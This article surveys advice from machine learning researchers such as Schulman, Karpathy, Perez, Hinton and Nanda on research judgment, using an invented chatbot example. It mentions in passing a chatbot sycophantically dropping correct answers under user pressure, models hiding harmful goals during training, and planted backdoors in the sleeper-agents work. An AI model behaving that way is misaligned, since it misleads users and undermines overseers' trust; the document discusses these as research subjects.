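# Common advice from senior machine learning researchers on research judgment

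## What the advice says and where it comes from

Research judgment, which machine learning researchers more often call research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended decisions in research. These include which question to spend six months on, which experiment to run tomorrow, whether an unexpected number is a discovery or a bug, and what conclusions a finished result supports. There is no formula for making these decisions, but experienced researchers have written down rules of thumb. They often advise looking at the raw data, starting with the simplest method, testing the part most likely to fail before building the rest, getting results quickly, and distrusting surprises. Most of the people giving this advice have done well-known work, and they write for students and new colleagues, largely from memory of their own projects.

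### How a machine learning experiment works

In machine learning, a person supplies examples rather than writing the rules a computer follows, as in ordinary programming, and an automatic procedure adjusts a model until its outputs fit those examples. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them.

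The parts are easier to see in an invented example. A team runs a chatbot that answers factual questions. The team asks it 1,000 questions, and it gets 800 right. After each right answer, the tester objects with something like "I don't think that's correct", and in 320 of the 800 cases the chatbot apologises and drops its answer. Its flip rate, the share of initially correct answers it abandons when the user objects, is 320/800, or 40%. The team wants to train the chatbot to stop doing this.

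The first step is to collect training data consisting of several thousand conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer and the assistant politely keeps it. During training, the model reads part of a conversation and assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. A formula called the loss turns those probabilities into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right continuation. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next few examples, thousands of times.

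The team's metric, the number it uses to score a result, is the flip rate. The team measures it on a test set, a group of questions it kept out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them.

Ethan Perez works on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he tells newcomers to watch both loss and accuracy, since test loss sometimes gets worse while accuracy improves. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each, and gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on six of them and 0.4 on the other four. Its accuracy is 60% and its average loss is 0.67. After more training, it gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. Accuracy rises to 80%, but the two confident mistakes raise the average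 loss to 1.0.

The result also depends on hyperparameters, settings that the team has to choose because training does not adjust them. For this kind of training, Perez singles out the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Chance affects the result too, through the random seed. This starting value for the computer's random number generator determines such things as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed might end at flip rates of 22% and 26%, in which case a four-point gain from a new idea could be due to chance.

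### Why neural networks fail silently

A program that expects a number and receives a word will usually stop with an error message. Mistakes in neural network code are much less likely to produce one. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) pointed out that the code can be wrong as a whole even when every line is valid. For example, programmers often enlarge a set of images by adding mirrored copies. If they forget to change the labels to match, an arrow that now points right keeps the label "left". The network can still do fairly well, because it learns to detect mirrored images and reverse its answer for them. An off-by-one error can also put the item a model is supposed to predict into its input. A programmer who means to cap the size of the weight adjustments may cap the loss instead, so that training ignores the most unusual examples.

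None of these errors stops the code, because training adapts a network to whatever it receives, including mistakes. Mislabelling the arrows lowers performance somewhat, while the off-by-one slip makes performance look better than it is. Errors like these, which let code run and give plausible but wrong numbers, are called silent bugs.

The invented team's formatting script could easily have a bug that deletes the user's objection from a third of the training conversations. Training would still finish, the loss would fall, and the flip rate might drop from 40% to 31%. Without an error message, the team would have no obvious reason to check the script, and might reasonably conclude that this sort of training helps a little and move on to another idea.

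A disappointing result could come from a bad idea, a badly chosen learning rate, too little data or a bug, and each calls for a different next step. John Schulman developed several widely used algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) observes that a promising idea may show no sign of working if a single detail is wrong, and that other ideas will fail however long one works on them. Programmers also have trouble finding the cause of a failure, but they can usually tell from a failed test roughly where to look. In machine learning the two cases look alike, so a researcher has to decide on thin evidence whether to keep working on an idea.

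### What counts as judgment, and why some of it comes slowly

Writers define research taste differently. For Schulman, it is the ability to choose the right problems, and he ranks it above technical skill. Chris Olah, known for work on what happens inside neural networks, uses nearly the same definition in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes it as an intuition that leads researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Defining taste as choosing problems leaves out other judgments that a project can depend on, such as whether that 31% reflects the idea or the script. A broader definition covers every open-ended decision from the first question to the write-up. It fits the advice better, since most of the rules concern what to do once the project is under way.

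The broad sense also helps explain why people get good at some parts of research long before others. The feedback loop for a single experiment, meaning the time from having the idea to seeing the result, may last hours or days. Finding out whether a whole project was a good idea often takes months, and Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of such feedback a year. Someone who runs an experiment every working day and finishes a project every four months gets feedback on experiment design well over two hundred times a year, but on project choice only three times. The feedback on project choice is also harder to interpret, because a project can fail through bad luck or poor execution as well as through a bad choice.

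Olah's remedy is to collect a lot of feedback that is easier to get but noisier. A junior researcher can ask a mentor to rate each of their ideas from 1 to 10. When someone else publishes an idea the researcher had but never tried, the researcher can also compare the outcome with what they expected. Written advice is a similar substitute, because it passes on what someone else learned from a few results to people who don't yet have results of their own.

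Senior researchers disagree about what a beginner should work on. Perez has published rough weights for what he looks for in collaborators: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly (45 points of it for speed of implementation), 20% for steering the project, and the rest for communication and teamwork. That seems to contradict Schulman, who puts the choice of problem first. They differ partly because Perez has often set the direction himself for first-time collaborators, and he says he gives execution more weight for them. He also thinks that most people can reach a good standard on his list with 6 to 18 months of trying, although he met some of the criteria himself only after five years of research. Schulman's ranking looks better suited to a student without a supervisor who sets the direction, since that student has to set it alone.

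### From Bell Labs to language models

This kind of advice is older than modern machine learning. In *You and Your Research*, a talk at Bell Communications Research, Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, admitted that his interest began in envy. At Los Alamos he had kept the computing machines running for physicists such as Feynman, Fermi and Bethe, and he wanted to know what made them different from him. He read biographies and questioned colleagues. Most of his answers are character traits such as courage and drive. Closer to a method is his view that good scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead but doubt it enough to notice where it fails. He cited Darwin, who wrote down every piece of evidence against his views because he would otherwise forget it. Machine learning researchers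 give similar advice about anomalies, results that current understanding does not predict.

Nielsen was a theoretical physicist running a small group at an Australian university when he wrote *Principles of Effective Research* (2004). The essay is about habits, self-discipline and the balance between learning and producing, and most of it would be equally useful to a chemist. Nielsen says he wrote it mainly for himself and that some of it may not apply to other people's situations.

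Schulman brought the genre into machine learning. He wrote his guide in December 2017 for a fellowship programme at OpenAI, posted it publicly in January 2020, and recommended Hamming and Nielsen at the top. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) used probability theory to formalize part of the advice, treating a project as a set of steps that may each fail and working out which to attempt first. He reports making little progress for more than a year before he adopted this approach and finishing about one project every four months afterwards, though he adds that other changes contributed. Karpathy's recipe, from April 2019, grew out of a tweet that listed common mistakes. The response convinced him that people needed a process for avoiding the mistakes more than a longer list, so he set out a sequence of checks from simple to complex.

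By the time Perez wrote, large language models had made some experiments much faster. He adopted Steinhardt's principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible and noted that sending a single message to a chatbot from a phone can sometimes do this. He estimated that this yields at least ten times as much information per unit of time as launching a large training run.

The most recent of these essays, Morris's *Zen and the Art of Machine Learning Research* (2026), returns to Hamming's theme of character. Its subtitle is "temperament over talent", and Morris argues that insight comes unpredictably to people who keep putting in the hours. But he is also wary of experience, because he has watched researchers who started before the era of very large models go on designing methods that work at small scale and will obviously fail at large scale. If he is right, some of the advice senior researchers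 give is already out of date.

Teachers and research groups now recommend these texts. MAIA's *Week 8*, the closing session of an AI safety course run by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends Schulman and Steinhardt, along with pieces by Perez and by Neel Nanda, whose 2025 essay covers how to write papers. One research group's handbook, *Machine Learning Guidelines*, lists Karpathy's recipe as essential reading. It also tells members to state their hypotheses before running experiments and to always establish baselines, the simple or existing methods that a new method must beat. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recalls spending a few days reading a dataset and giving each human annotator personal feedback, after which the data "turned out great". *My most common advice for junior researchers* puts quick sanity checks first.

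Many of these authors have read one another's work, and some say so. A rule that appears in five essays therefore has weaker support than if five people had reached it independently, and how well the rules work is a separate question.

### The recurring rules

| Rule | Who states it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Work on something that would matter if it succeeded | Hamming, Schulman | Which project to start |
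| Read a few papers closely and do not wait to have read them all | Nielsen, Morris | When to stop reading and try something |
| Write down what you expect before you run the experiment | Karpathy, *Machine Learning Guidelines* | Whether an experiment can answer the question |
| Find out cheaply whether the doubtful parts can work | Steinhardt, Perez | What to do first |
| Get a simple baseline running before anything elaborate | Karpathy, Steinhardt | What the new method has to beat |
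| Shorten the feedback loop | Perez | How large to make each experiment |
| Read the raw data yourself | Karpathy, Steinhardt, Wei | Whether the data are what they seem |
| Run sanity checks before trusting a result | Karpathy, *My most common advice for junior researchers* | Whether to believe a number |
| Keep track of results that do not fit | Hamming | Which anomaly deserves time |
| Do not drop a problem too soon | Schulman | Whether to continue |

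Several of these rules have an opposite that is also good advice. Schulman thinks switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely, while the first failure Olah lists is growing too attached to one direction. Advice about speed also differs. Karpathy says a "fast and furious" approach to training neural networks only leads to suffering, and that patience and attention to detail go with success, but Perez gives speed of implementation more weight than anything else on his list.

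Karpathy and Perez are partly talking about different work. Karpathy has in mind training a network on a new problem, where bugs can go unnoticed in many places. Perez would begin by sending 10 to 100 messages to existing models, which needs no code. The team with the 40% flip rate will do both kinds of work, perhaps in the same week. Typing objections into a chat window to see when the chatbot gives in takes an afternoon, and the team would gain little by doing it slowly. The faulty formatting script matters when the team trains on several thousand conversations.

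## Choosing a project: start from a goal or from an idea

The team with the 40% flip rate already knows what it wants to achieve, but many projects begin with a paper. A researcher reads how someone did X, thinks of a better way to do it, and sets out to test the idea. Schulman calls this idea-driven research. In goal-driven research, a researcher picks a new capability they want to see, tries the existing methods on it, and develops new ones where those fall short. The two overlap, because a better method for object detection also serves the goals of that subfield. Schulman therefore reserves "goal-driven" for goals more specific than those of a whole subfield, usually making something work for the first time.

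An idea-driven version of the flip-rate project might start from a published training method that cuts flips by a quarter and a hunch that better filtering of the training conversations would cut them by a third. A goal-driven version would start from the goal of building a chatbot that keeps its correct answers under pressure but still gives up wrong ones when the user's objection is valid. The team would then use any method that worked, such as new data or a better prompt.

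Schulman recommends goal-driven work for most people, mainly because it lowers the risk of duplication. Researchers read the same papers and get similar ideas from them, so another group may well publish first. He thinks few people have the exceptionally deep understanding and unusual perspective needed to avoid this. A specific goal is an easier way to get an unusual perspective, because it leads researchers to questions that nobody else has had a reason to ask. He also finds goals more motivating over a long project, and thinks they let a team work on different parts of a problem together, whereas idea-driven work suits one or two people.

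These are impressions from one career, and the point about duplication holds only while few others share the goal. Perez suggests talking for half an hour with any group that seems to be doing the same thing. In his experience, the other group is almost always solving a somewhat different problem. If the problem is the same, he would join forces with them or switch projects.

In *How to do research*, McAllister turns the goal-driven approach into a procedure in which a researcher works out which components the goal needs, learns the state of the art for each, and solves one when the time is right. A researcher who tries too early lacks the tools to make headway, and one who tries too late can make only small improvements. Wei draws a related contrast in "Method-driven vs problem-driven research", a 2025 note in *Thoughts*. Starting from a method and looking for a problem to apply it to is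 a third option, and researchers have found the most important problem for some methods long after those methods were invented.

### The robot that learned to run

For the second half of his PhD, Schulman wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning. He considered two families of methods. In Q-learning, a network estimates the future reward from each possible action, and the system picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making actions that led to more reward more likely. Schulman explored Q-learning and concluded it was a poor fit for locomotion. Policy gradients seemed easier to analyse mathematically, and he was good at optimization.

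Schulman was getting his first results on making a humanoid run when DeepMind showed that a version of Q-learning could play Atari video games. Many researchers switched to improving Q-learning on the same games. Schulman had a reason not to switch, so he continued his project. The humanoid eventually ran, and the project led to the algorithms TRPO and later PPO, which became his best-known work.

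In an earlier project, Schulman worked toward a goal of his adviser, Pieter Abbeel, who wanted robots to handle soft objects. Schulman chose to start with tying knots in rope. The project's most influential result was his work on a subproblem, trajectory optimization, which is the planning of efficient movements.

Schulman warns against taking a goal too literally, because there is often a dull way to reach it that teaches nobody anything. In the locomotion project, he kept the algorithm free of knowledge specific to running. He adjusted the inputs and rewards a little by hand to get the first signs of progress, but he kept those changes simple and did not let them shape the method. The chatbot team could bring its flip rate to zero by instructing the model always to repeat its first answer, but the model would then also repeat its 200 wrong answers, however good the user's objection.

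OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a similar use of goals in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk. He says the company has mainly used mathematics benchmarks as a "North Star" for improving its technology in general, because solutions are easy to check and problems can be arbitrarily hard.

A goal also makes small improvements more valuable, because they can add up. Schulman thinks nobody will use a method that gains 10% on its own unless it takes only two lines of code. But he points out that the 2012 image-recognition system of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no radically new component. It combined many small improvements, and the overall gain surprised almost everyone.

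### The case against ambitious objectives

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) makes the most developed argument against starting from a goal. The argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. Visitors saw a set of images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked the ones they liked. The program then made altered copies of the chosen networks, and the visitors picked again. Anyone could continue from a picture that someone else had published. One line of descent reached a convincing skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't looking for a skull.

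In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then used six pictures from Picbreeder as targets. They used the same algorithm and matched Picbreeder's settings wherever they could, but replaced the human visitors with an automatic procedure that selected images by how closely they matched the target. The algorithm never reproduced the more complex pictures. It reproduced the simpler ones, but with much larger networks than the originals. Since the algorithm had produced all six before, its limits could not explain the failure. Woolley and Stanley attributed the failure to the target itself, because a search for a skull discards the doughnut and the dish, which don't look like skulls.

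Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found something similar with simulated robots. A robot rewarded for getting close to the exit of a maze may get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards only behaviour that differs from what came before. It did significantly better than the goal-based method in a maze and in a two-legged walking task.

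Stanley draws a lesson for people: "To achieve our highest goals we must be willing to abandon them". He adds that it is in a researcher's interest for others to take paths the researcher thinks are wrong, since those paths may lay the stepping stones for the researcher's own greatest discoveries. Schulman's career is a good example. His work on teaching simulated robots to run led to PPO, and Mukherjee points out in *Chase capability* (2025) that developers of leading language models still use variants of it. Someone who wanted a better chatbot in 2015 would have had little reason to work on simulated robots.

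The experiments are weaker evidence about researchers than about search algorithms. Woolley and Stanley's program judged every step by its resemblance to the final picture, but people with a goal don't have to. Schulman worked on trajectory optimization because he could see that the robot needed it, even though it looks nothing like a knot. Picbreeder's visitors chose what interested them, which takes some taste, rather than choosing at random. A maze also allows a limited range of behaviour, so a search for novelty will soon reach the exit. Research has no such limit, so a person could spend a whole career producing novel but useless results.

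The two sides disagree about whether anyone can recognise the stepping stones to a goal in advance. The team working on the flip rate probably can, because it needs conversations with objections in them, a way to train on them and a test. For a goal decades away, Stanley and Lehman are more likely to be right. Their argument applies less to Schulman's approach than it first seems to, because he insists on general solutions. If the goal turns out to be bad, or the method matters more elsewhere, others can still use a general method. A robot controller full of special rules about legs would have been no use for training language models.

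### Prototypes and threats in alignment research

In alignment research, the top-down route often starts from a threat, such as a model that hides a harmful goal and behaves well during training. The researcher asks what would help against it and works back to an experiment. Perez uses this route, but in an early 2024 interview he argued that alignment researchers probably underrate working bottom-up. When he works this way, he tries something that looks promising, sees whether it works, and fills in the motivation along the way. He once woke up wondering how a model would answer a particular question about its own situation, so he asked some models. When a day of such experiments produces something interesting, he writes it up with a short motivation, sends it to colleagues, and uses their reactions to help decide whether to continue.

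Perez thinks the bottom-up approach works best just after a new capability or a clearly better generation of models appears, when there are many easy discoveries to make. It works less well where others have already made them, or where the open question is conceptual. For example, the "sleeper agents" project tested whether safety training removes hidden bad behaviour that researchers have deliberately planted in a model. Before the project, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what sort of model would be worth building, a question no quick experiment could have settled. Perez also warns that a purely bottom-up approach is probably less effective for junior researchers, unless a mentor can tell them whether the direction is well motivated.

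A commenter on the interview objected that choosing whatever is quick and widely discussed will reliably produce publications with almost no effect, because someone else would have done much the same work. Schulman has the same worry about duplication, though he applies it to ideas that come from papers rather than chat windows. The objection seems strongest for the experiments that are easiest to run. But Perez says that in many areas people have talked about a problem for a while and nobody has turned it into an experiment. If so, a person who spends an afternoon running that experiment does add something.

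A single project can also combine both routes. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez wanted hard questions with unknown answers so he could test ways of supervising models on problems that people cannot solve. He searched published Google queries but found them mostly factual and dull. A colleague suggested having a language model write the questions, and sent him some excellent ones right after the meeting. This method suited a different goal better, so the project changed direction that week and became a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave.

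### Interpretability researchers disagree about the goal

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse engineer networks almost completely. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this goal to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team would now measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real aim.

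The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. These are extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of features, which researchers hope to interpret. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and got better at reconstructing the original activity from few features. But nobody could say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant, or how low it had to be. The team learned more when it tested an important prediction, that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't. The team cut back its work on autoencoders, though it still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

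Nanda's team still allows for curiosity, provided researchers set a time limit and then check their insights on some task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity more freely. It takes an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check, but not particularly before that. Nanda's team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this kind of work and expects that many readers could not safely copy its approach.

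Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that full understanding is worth pursuing because future systems will probably look very different from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working. He also sees measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), which together had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it had trained to be easier to interpret.

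Both camps are goal-driven in Schulman's sense, but Gao's goal is much further away, so Stanley and Lehman's argument should apply most strongly to it. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so the field has to make progress on weaker tests and hope that this eventually leads to success on the strictest ones. Nanda's team has the opposite problem, since a nearby task may reward work that is useful only for that task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that the research that survives will be whatever beat simpler methods on a task, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, doubts that anyone could have worked out in advance how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would matter.

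Nanda's team concedes that it may be sacrificing breakthroughs, but argues that curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, so the next researcher should probably do something pragmatic. That is compatible with Stanley's advice to let others take other paths. But the team admits that it finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious research is.

### What a risky choice earns

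Large-scale evidence on such choices comes mostly from other sciences. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry for *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, later published in the *American Sociological Review*). They built a network of chemicals, linking two once they had appeared in the same article. A new article could then repeat known links, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in articles were repeats. The mix of strategies hardly changed over the period, even though untried links grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times.

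Published novel work was cited more than published repeat work, on average. The table gives average citations in the three years after publication for articles from 1983 to 2002. Its last column shows how likely a project must be to produce a paper, relative to a repeat project, for the two to have equal expected citations.

| Type of article | Average citations | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
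| Only known links | 8.38 | 1 |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 0.65 |

If 80% of repeat projects lead to a paper, each project receives an average of 0.8 × 8.38, or 6.7, citations. A project seeking a new link would have to succeed 61% of the time to match that. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed so often, and conclude that citations alone do not make the risk worthwhile. This step is a judgment, because they could not observe failed projects. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had used novel strategies more often than typical scientists. Foster's explanation, in *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), is that scientists who innovate "are playing for posterity". The prize data cannot show how many others took the same risk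 and won nothing.

None of this compares goals with ideas directly, since a goal-driven project can use familiar combinations and an idea from a paper can lead to a new one. The study is more relevant to Schulman's advice to aim high, and suggests that a student who needs publications soon takes a real risk by following it. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) quotes Evans proposing that funders back individual scientists rather than projects, so that each scientist can spread risk across several projects. He also mentions Hamming's old employer, Bell Labs, which rewarded people as a group.

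In *Practicing AI research*, Wei describes a friend's version of the same trade-off. Researchers can work on a popular topic and do it better than everyone else, which is safer but takes very hard work, or they can look for the next popular topic, which is riskier but potentially much more rewarding. Wei began by trying to get as many conference acceptances as he could. He thinks that was a fine goal for getting into a PhD programme or finding a job, but says he pursued it too far, which led to some of his incremental work in 2021.

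## How much to read before starting

Senior researchers disagree about how much to read before starting. Schulman recommends reading a lot, including textbooks, which most machine learning students stop reading after their courses end. Perez considers reading papers a poor use of time compared with running experiments. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, advises reading a little and then trusting one's intuitions.

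### Textbooks, abstracts or intuition

Schulman suggests splitting reading time about evenly between textbooks and papers early in a career. A typical conference paper has one new idea and a background section too short to teach anything, and readers often spend longer on the notation than on the idea. A good textbook presents decades of ideas in a sensible order and with consistent notation. He also likes PhD theses, especially the introductions and conclusions, where an expert surveys the whole field. He suggests reimplementing the method from a favourite paper and comparing the result with the published one. This gives faster feedback than original research because the researcher knows what result to expect. For example, if a paper reports a flip rate of 15% and the reimplementation gets 30%, the researcher knows to look for a difference between the two.

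Perez has a low opinion of reading, with three exceptions. He thinks it is worthwhile at the start of a project, when a researcher needs to know what others have done and can pick up useful tricks, and when a very relevant paper comes out halfway through. He also makes an exception for areas of alignment with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). He reads the title, abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper, and usually stops once he has the main idea. He reads directly related papers, which he considers rare and valuable, from start to finish, sometimes with the appendix.

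Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers are answering different questions. Schulman sets aside time for textbooks to build general knowledge, apart from any current project. Perez is asking what will advance a project this week, and his experiments on language models are often quick. Suppose two days of reading have a one in five chance of turning up a paper that makes the planned experiment unnecessary. If the experiment takes half a day, the reading saves a tenth of a day on average and isn't worth it, but if the experiment takes 30 days, the reading saves an average of six days.

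Hinton advises "creative researchers" to read a little, notice something that everybody seems to be doing wrong, and work out how to do it right. He passed on this advice, which came from his own adviser, in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course with Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team. He accepts that the usual advice, to read for several years before working on your own ideas, may suit some researchers. Ng replied that he usually tells people to replicate papers, which limits how many they can get through. Hinton agreed that replication reveals the little tricks a method needs to work, so his view is closer to Schulman's than his advice to read a little suggests.

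### Rediscovery and inherited assumptions

Someone who reads too little may spend months on an idea that others have already had. This happened with backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change all the weights in a network to improve its answers. Hinton, whom the press has sometimes credited with inventing it, told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that many people had invented versions of it before his collaborator David Rumelhart, mostly without knowing of one another.

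Hinton worries that readers absorb a field's mistaken beliefs along with its facts. In a Nobel Week interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalls that most AI researchers once thought it hopeless to have a neural network learn everything, because they believed knowledge had to be innate or come from symbolic rules. Their journals basically refused papers on neural networks. A student who spent three years reading those journals would have learned many reasons not to try the method that now underlies nearly all of AI.

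Hinton's argument for ignoring such opinions is that a person's intuitions are either good or bad. If they are good, following them will eventually lead to success, and if they are bad, it doesn't matter what the person does. This treats intuitions as fixed, although Hinton also tells students to read enough to start developing some. It also overlooks that people with poor intuitions can still do useful work by executing other people's ideas well, and Schulman sees no shame in working on ideas that others suggest.

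Hinton told Ng that when other people call a good idea complete rubbish, that is a sign it is a really good one, "unless you're wrong". At the time he was promoting capsules, a way of grouping the units in a network, and reviewers kept rejecting his papers about them. He hoped capsules would become one of the field's big breakthroughs, but they never came into wide use. In 2024 he gave more careful advice, saying that a researcher with an unpopular idea should keep it until they have figured out why it is wrong, and that most such ideas are wrong. Following that advice requires finding the best objections, and the literature is one place to look for them.

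### What seeing an example does to new ideas

Design researchers have tested whether seeing someone else's solution narrows people's own ideas. In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave engineering students an hour to produce as many designs as they liked for a simple product. All the students received a written brief, and one group also received a picture of an existing design. According to *Using Precedents in a Design Task*, the researchers counted how many features of that design appeared in the students' own. Students who had seen the picture reused significantly more of them, including obvious flaws, an effect Jansson and Smith called design fixation.

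People also repeated the example's omissions. In a task about a measuring cup for blind people, the example had no overflow device, and those who had seen it tended to leave one out too. Similarly, if the first paper the chatbot team reads tests only objections to correct answers, the team may forget to check whether its model still abandons wrong ones when challenged.

Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, found the same effect with examples that didn't solve any problem. They asked 94 students to invent toys. About half first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, each of which included a ball. On average, 31% of the toys these students drew had a ball, compared with 11% for students who saw no examples. Students in both groups drew about three toys each.

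In a later experiment, the researchers asked students to draw imaginary animals. They warned one group that examples restrict creativity and told it to make its ideas as different as possible. The examples' features still appeared in 33% of that group's drawings on average, compared with 25% for students who saw the examples without a warning and 16% for those who saw no examples. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups could be due to chance.

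Experience only partly protects against fixation. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues asked engineering design academics at a 2008 workshop to invent devices for shelling peanuts without electricity. Those who saw a poor example fixated on it and were only partly aware of it. A list of other directions to consider reduced the fixation. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers reduced fixation by describing the example's shortcomings, so specific criticism may help where a general warning does not.

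These findings seem to favour Hinton, but researchers who avoid other people's work still have assumptions and can become fixated on them. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes an experiment in which about 120 students worked on a design problem. Half saw an example, and the others had to sketch a first design of their own. The students without an example produced more designs afterwards, but they fixated on their own first idea more than the others did on the example.

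Copying can also be useful. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples explored fewer kinds of ideas, but their ideas were more novel. Solutions with more elements copied from the examples also tended to be better. A single uncommon example helped most.

These experiments are indirect evidence about research. The participants had minutes or hours to sketch a product, whereas a researcher has months to discover that a borrowed feature was a mistake. Still, the experiments make it plausible that people copy without noticing, and that resolving to be original does little to prevent it.

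### What highly cited papers draw on

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields. For every pair of sources in a paper's reference list, they recorded which two journals the sources came from. They then compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur if all the citations were shuffled at random. They counted pairs that occurred more often than chance as conventional and rarer ones as unusual.

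Each paper got one score for whether its typical pair was more conventional than that of most papers, and another for whether the most unusual tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. The table shows how many of every 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000 became hits, meaning they were among the most cited 5% eight years after publication.

| Typical pair of sources | No unusual tail | Unusual tail |
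|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Less conventional | 2.05 | 5.33 |

The most successful papers were firmly grounded in familiar work and added something from elsewhere, a combination found in only 6.7% of papers. In this data, the reading Schulman recommends and the break with convention Hinton recommends worked well together.

But a reference list doesn't show when the authors read each source, and they may have found the unusual one after the experiments. Citations also measure how much attention a paper received, not whether it was right. Uzzi's team found unusual pairings in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers with one, so a colleague from another field may be a good substitute for reading that field's journals.

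### When the field is new

A new field has less literature, and it may be unreliable, partly because published comparisons often are. Neel Nanda warns newcomers to interpretability not to defer too much to a leading review of the field's open problems, because it is largely a collection of sections written by opinionated researchers. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, then start small research projects and read more when they notice a gap in their knowledge.

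Perez's reassurance that other groups are rarely solving the same problem is mainly about current competitors. Older work in a neighbouring field is easier to miss because it may use different terms. Long before the "sleeper agents" project, security researchers had studied backdoors, hidden behaviours in neural networks that a trigger sets off. Perez lists backdoors among the topics where alignment researchers should read earlier work. Someone who searched only for papers on deceptive AI could miss the backdoor studies and reinvent their methods.

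The chatbot team has the same problem, because a search for "flip rate" might miss related work that uses other terms. Alignment researchers call a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear sycophancy, and psychologists have studied people who abandon correct answers under social pressure as conformity. In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton says he and his colleagues devised a learning rule for neural networks before neuroscientists described something similar in the brain. He considers the two the same algorithm with the direction reversed, but they have quite different names.

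Language models make such searches easier, because a researcher can describe a behaviour in plain words and ask what other fields call it. In September 2025, Nanda recommended using them to find papers, summarise them and answer questions about them. To guard against invented claims, he suggests asking for supporting quotations and checking that they are real, or asking a second model to criticise the answer harshly. He admits that he often doesn't bother. This is one researcher's practice, and it doesn't show how much relevant work such searches miss.

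A literature search can't find unpublished work. In 1973, Hinton built a simple system with "fast weights", which change and fade quickly and so act as a short-term memory. He didn't publish it, and a paper using the idea came out more than 40 years later.

### A reading order for the chatbot project

Before reading anything, the team should spend an hour writing down several explanations for why the chatbot gives in, and several ways to test them. The team needs several explanations because people also get attached to their own first idea. Then it should find the right search terms, skim the abstracts and first figures of perhaps a dozen papers, and read one paper closely. Two days should be enough if the members already know how to train a language model. If they don't, they should first work through a textbook or a coding tutorial. After the reading, the team can start sending messages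 to the chatbot.

The first results will show which papers matter. If the chatbot gives in mainly when users claim to be experts, the team should read the papers on that behavior in full, including the appendices. The team should also reimplement the closest existing method at this point, since it will need that method for comparison anyway. For each paper, it should list what the experiment left out, because a specific list of flaws seems to protect against copying better than a general intention to be original.

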